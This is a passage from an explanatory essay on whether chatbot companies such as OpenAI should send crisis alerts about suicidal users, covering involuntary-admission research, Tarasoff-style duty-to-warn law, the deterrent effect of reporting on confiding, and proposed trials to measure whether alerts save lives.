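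Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy avoided this problem in a 2025 study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Chance largely determined which doctor assessed a person for involuntary admission, and some doctors admitted people more readily than others, so the researchers could compare similar people who had seen different doctors. Among people whom some doctors would admit and others would not, admission roughly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. Lost earnings and disrupted housing may partly explain this.

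This is much stronger evidence of harm than a raw death rate, but it comes from one American county, and some of the overdoses may have been accidents. It also does not apply to patients whom every doctor would admit, and forced admission may save some of their lives. But an automated detector would probably add mostly borderline cases, because families and doctors already notice many of the obvious ones. If the result holds elsewhere, forced admission does the most damage to these borderline patients.

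### Clinicians' duties to warn or protect

For decades, therapists have had to decide whom to tell when a patient threatens someone. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman, and he later killed her without anyone having warned her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to somebody else must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. Other American states have since adopted different rules, some requiring a warning and others only permitting one.

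Courts have treated suicide differently from threats to others. In *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978), a Californian appeal court ruled that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a patient who died by suicide. It accepted that psychiatrists must still take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide, such as closer supervision or a change of treatment. American health privacy rules permit but do not require clinicians to tell someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat. In Britain, the General Medical Council advises doctors that they should usually respect a competent adult's refusal to let them share information, even if this puts that adult, but nobody else, at risk of death.

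A therapist's duty to protect and duty of confidentiality depend on the therapist's professional relationship with a patient. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot has no such relationship with its users, so it doesn't have the duty to protect or, in the United States, the duty of confidentiality. New York and California require companion chatbots to refer the user to a crisis service, but don't require them to alert a third party. Courts hearing the current lawsuits could still find that a company owed its users more than it gave them.

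OpenAI's policy resembles the *Tarasoff* rule. The company trains ChatGPT to steer users who want to hurt themselves towards help, but its reviewers can report a user to the police if they find an imminent threat to other people (Gizmodo, *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests.

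OpenAI said that referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held the man for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI passed on his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Recipients who can detain someone need the whole conversation, though a friend who is only going to phone the person needs hardly any of it.

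Companies also face pressure to report more. According to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the Canadian community of Tumbler Ridge, which had suffered a violent attack, for not telling police about an account the company had banned. If companies expect to be blamed for every death they failed to warn about but not for needless police visits, they will send too many alerts. A legal duty to report that covered suicide would need to take both missed warnings and needless visits into account.

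### The fear of being reported

In 2020, Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 people who had chosen to see a therapist why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from that therapist. About 70% feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. The study included only people who had concealed their thoughts, so it does not show how common concealment is.

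Rules that require warnings may have a similar effect. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that state laws requiring therapists to warn of violence had raised homicide rates by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. States that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, and findings about violence may not apply to suicide, but the result is a reason not to assume that more reporting means more safety.

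How much deterrence it would take to cancel the benefit of alerts depends on how much good the conversation does by itself. If *R* is the number of attempts that the chatbot's replies would prevent alone, and *A* is the number that alerts would prevent on top of that if everyone kept confiding, alerts do more good than harm when:

share of people who stop confiding < *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

Suppose that 1,000 people in danger confide in a chatbot, its replies prevent 50 attempts, and alerts would prevent another 50. Alerts then prevent more attempts overall as long as they deter fewer than half of these people from confiding. If the replies prevent 200 attempts and alerts would still add 50, the benefit disappears once alerts deter a fifth of them. So as chatbots get better at supporting people, alerts that nobody can refuse become harder to justify.

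Voluntary alerts largely avoid this problem. A man who dreads a call from his brother doesn't have to enrol, and he then has no reason to hold anything back if he believes the company won't alert anyone without his consent. An alert to a friend is also less frightening than one to the police. But voluntary alerts miss many people in danger. A company could reach more of them by inviting more users to enrol before it considers sending alerts without consent.

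### Finding out whether alerts save lives

OpenAI could start by publishing how many people have enrolled, how many conversations its software flags, how many alerts its reviewers send and how long they take. It already publishes comparable counts, such as the 28 emergency requests for user data from governments that its *Trust & transparency* page lists for the first half of 2026. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, would be an obvious place for the alert figures, but Rijo points out that OpenAI has not listed what the report will measure.

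Those figures would show whether the alerts work as OpenAI describes, but not whether they save lives. A trial could test that without withholding an alert from anyone who had asked for one. Researchers would recruit adults who had already shown signs of risk and invite a random half to name a contact, though everyone could still enrol through the settings. Independent interviewers would then ask both groups about suicide attempts, including people who had stopped talking to the chatbot, so that the result would account for any harm the alerts might do by putting people off using it, as well as any benefit.

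The trial's size would depend mostly on how many people accepted the invitation. Suppose 5% of participants would otherwise attempt suicide within three months, and having a contact reduces this to 4%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 57,000 people if the invitation raised enrolment by 50 percentage points, but about 1.5 million if it raised enrolment by only ten.

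An easier method would be to adapt the approach of the Allegheny study. If OpenAI gives each flagged conversation to whichever reviewer is free, some users will by chance get a reviewer who sends alerts readily, and others will get one who seldom does. Comparing what happened to the two groups would show whether alerts help in borderline cases, without any change to how the system works. But OpenAI would have to ask users and their contacts what happened afterwards, which Facebook seldom found out about its own alerts.
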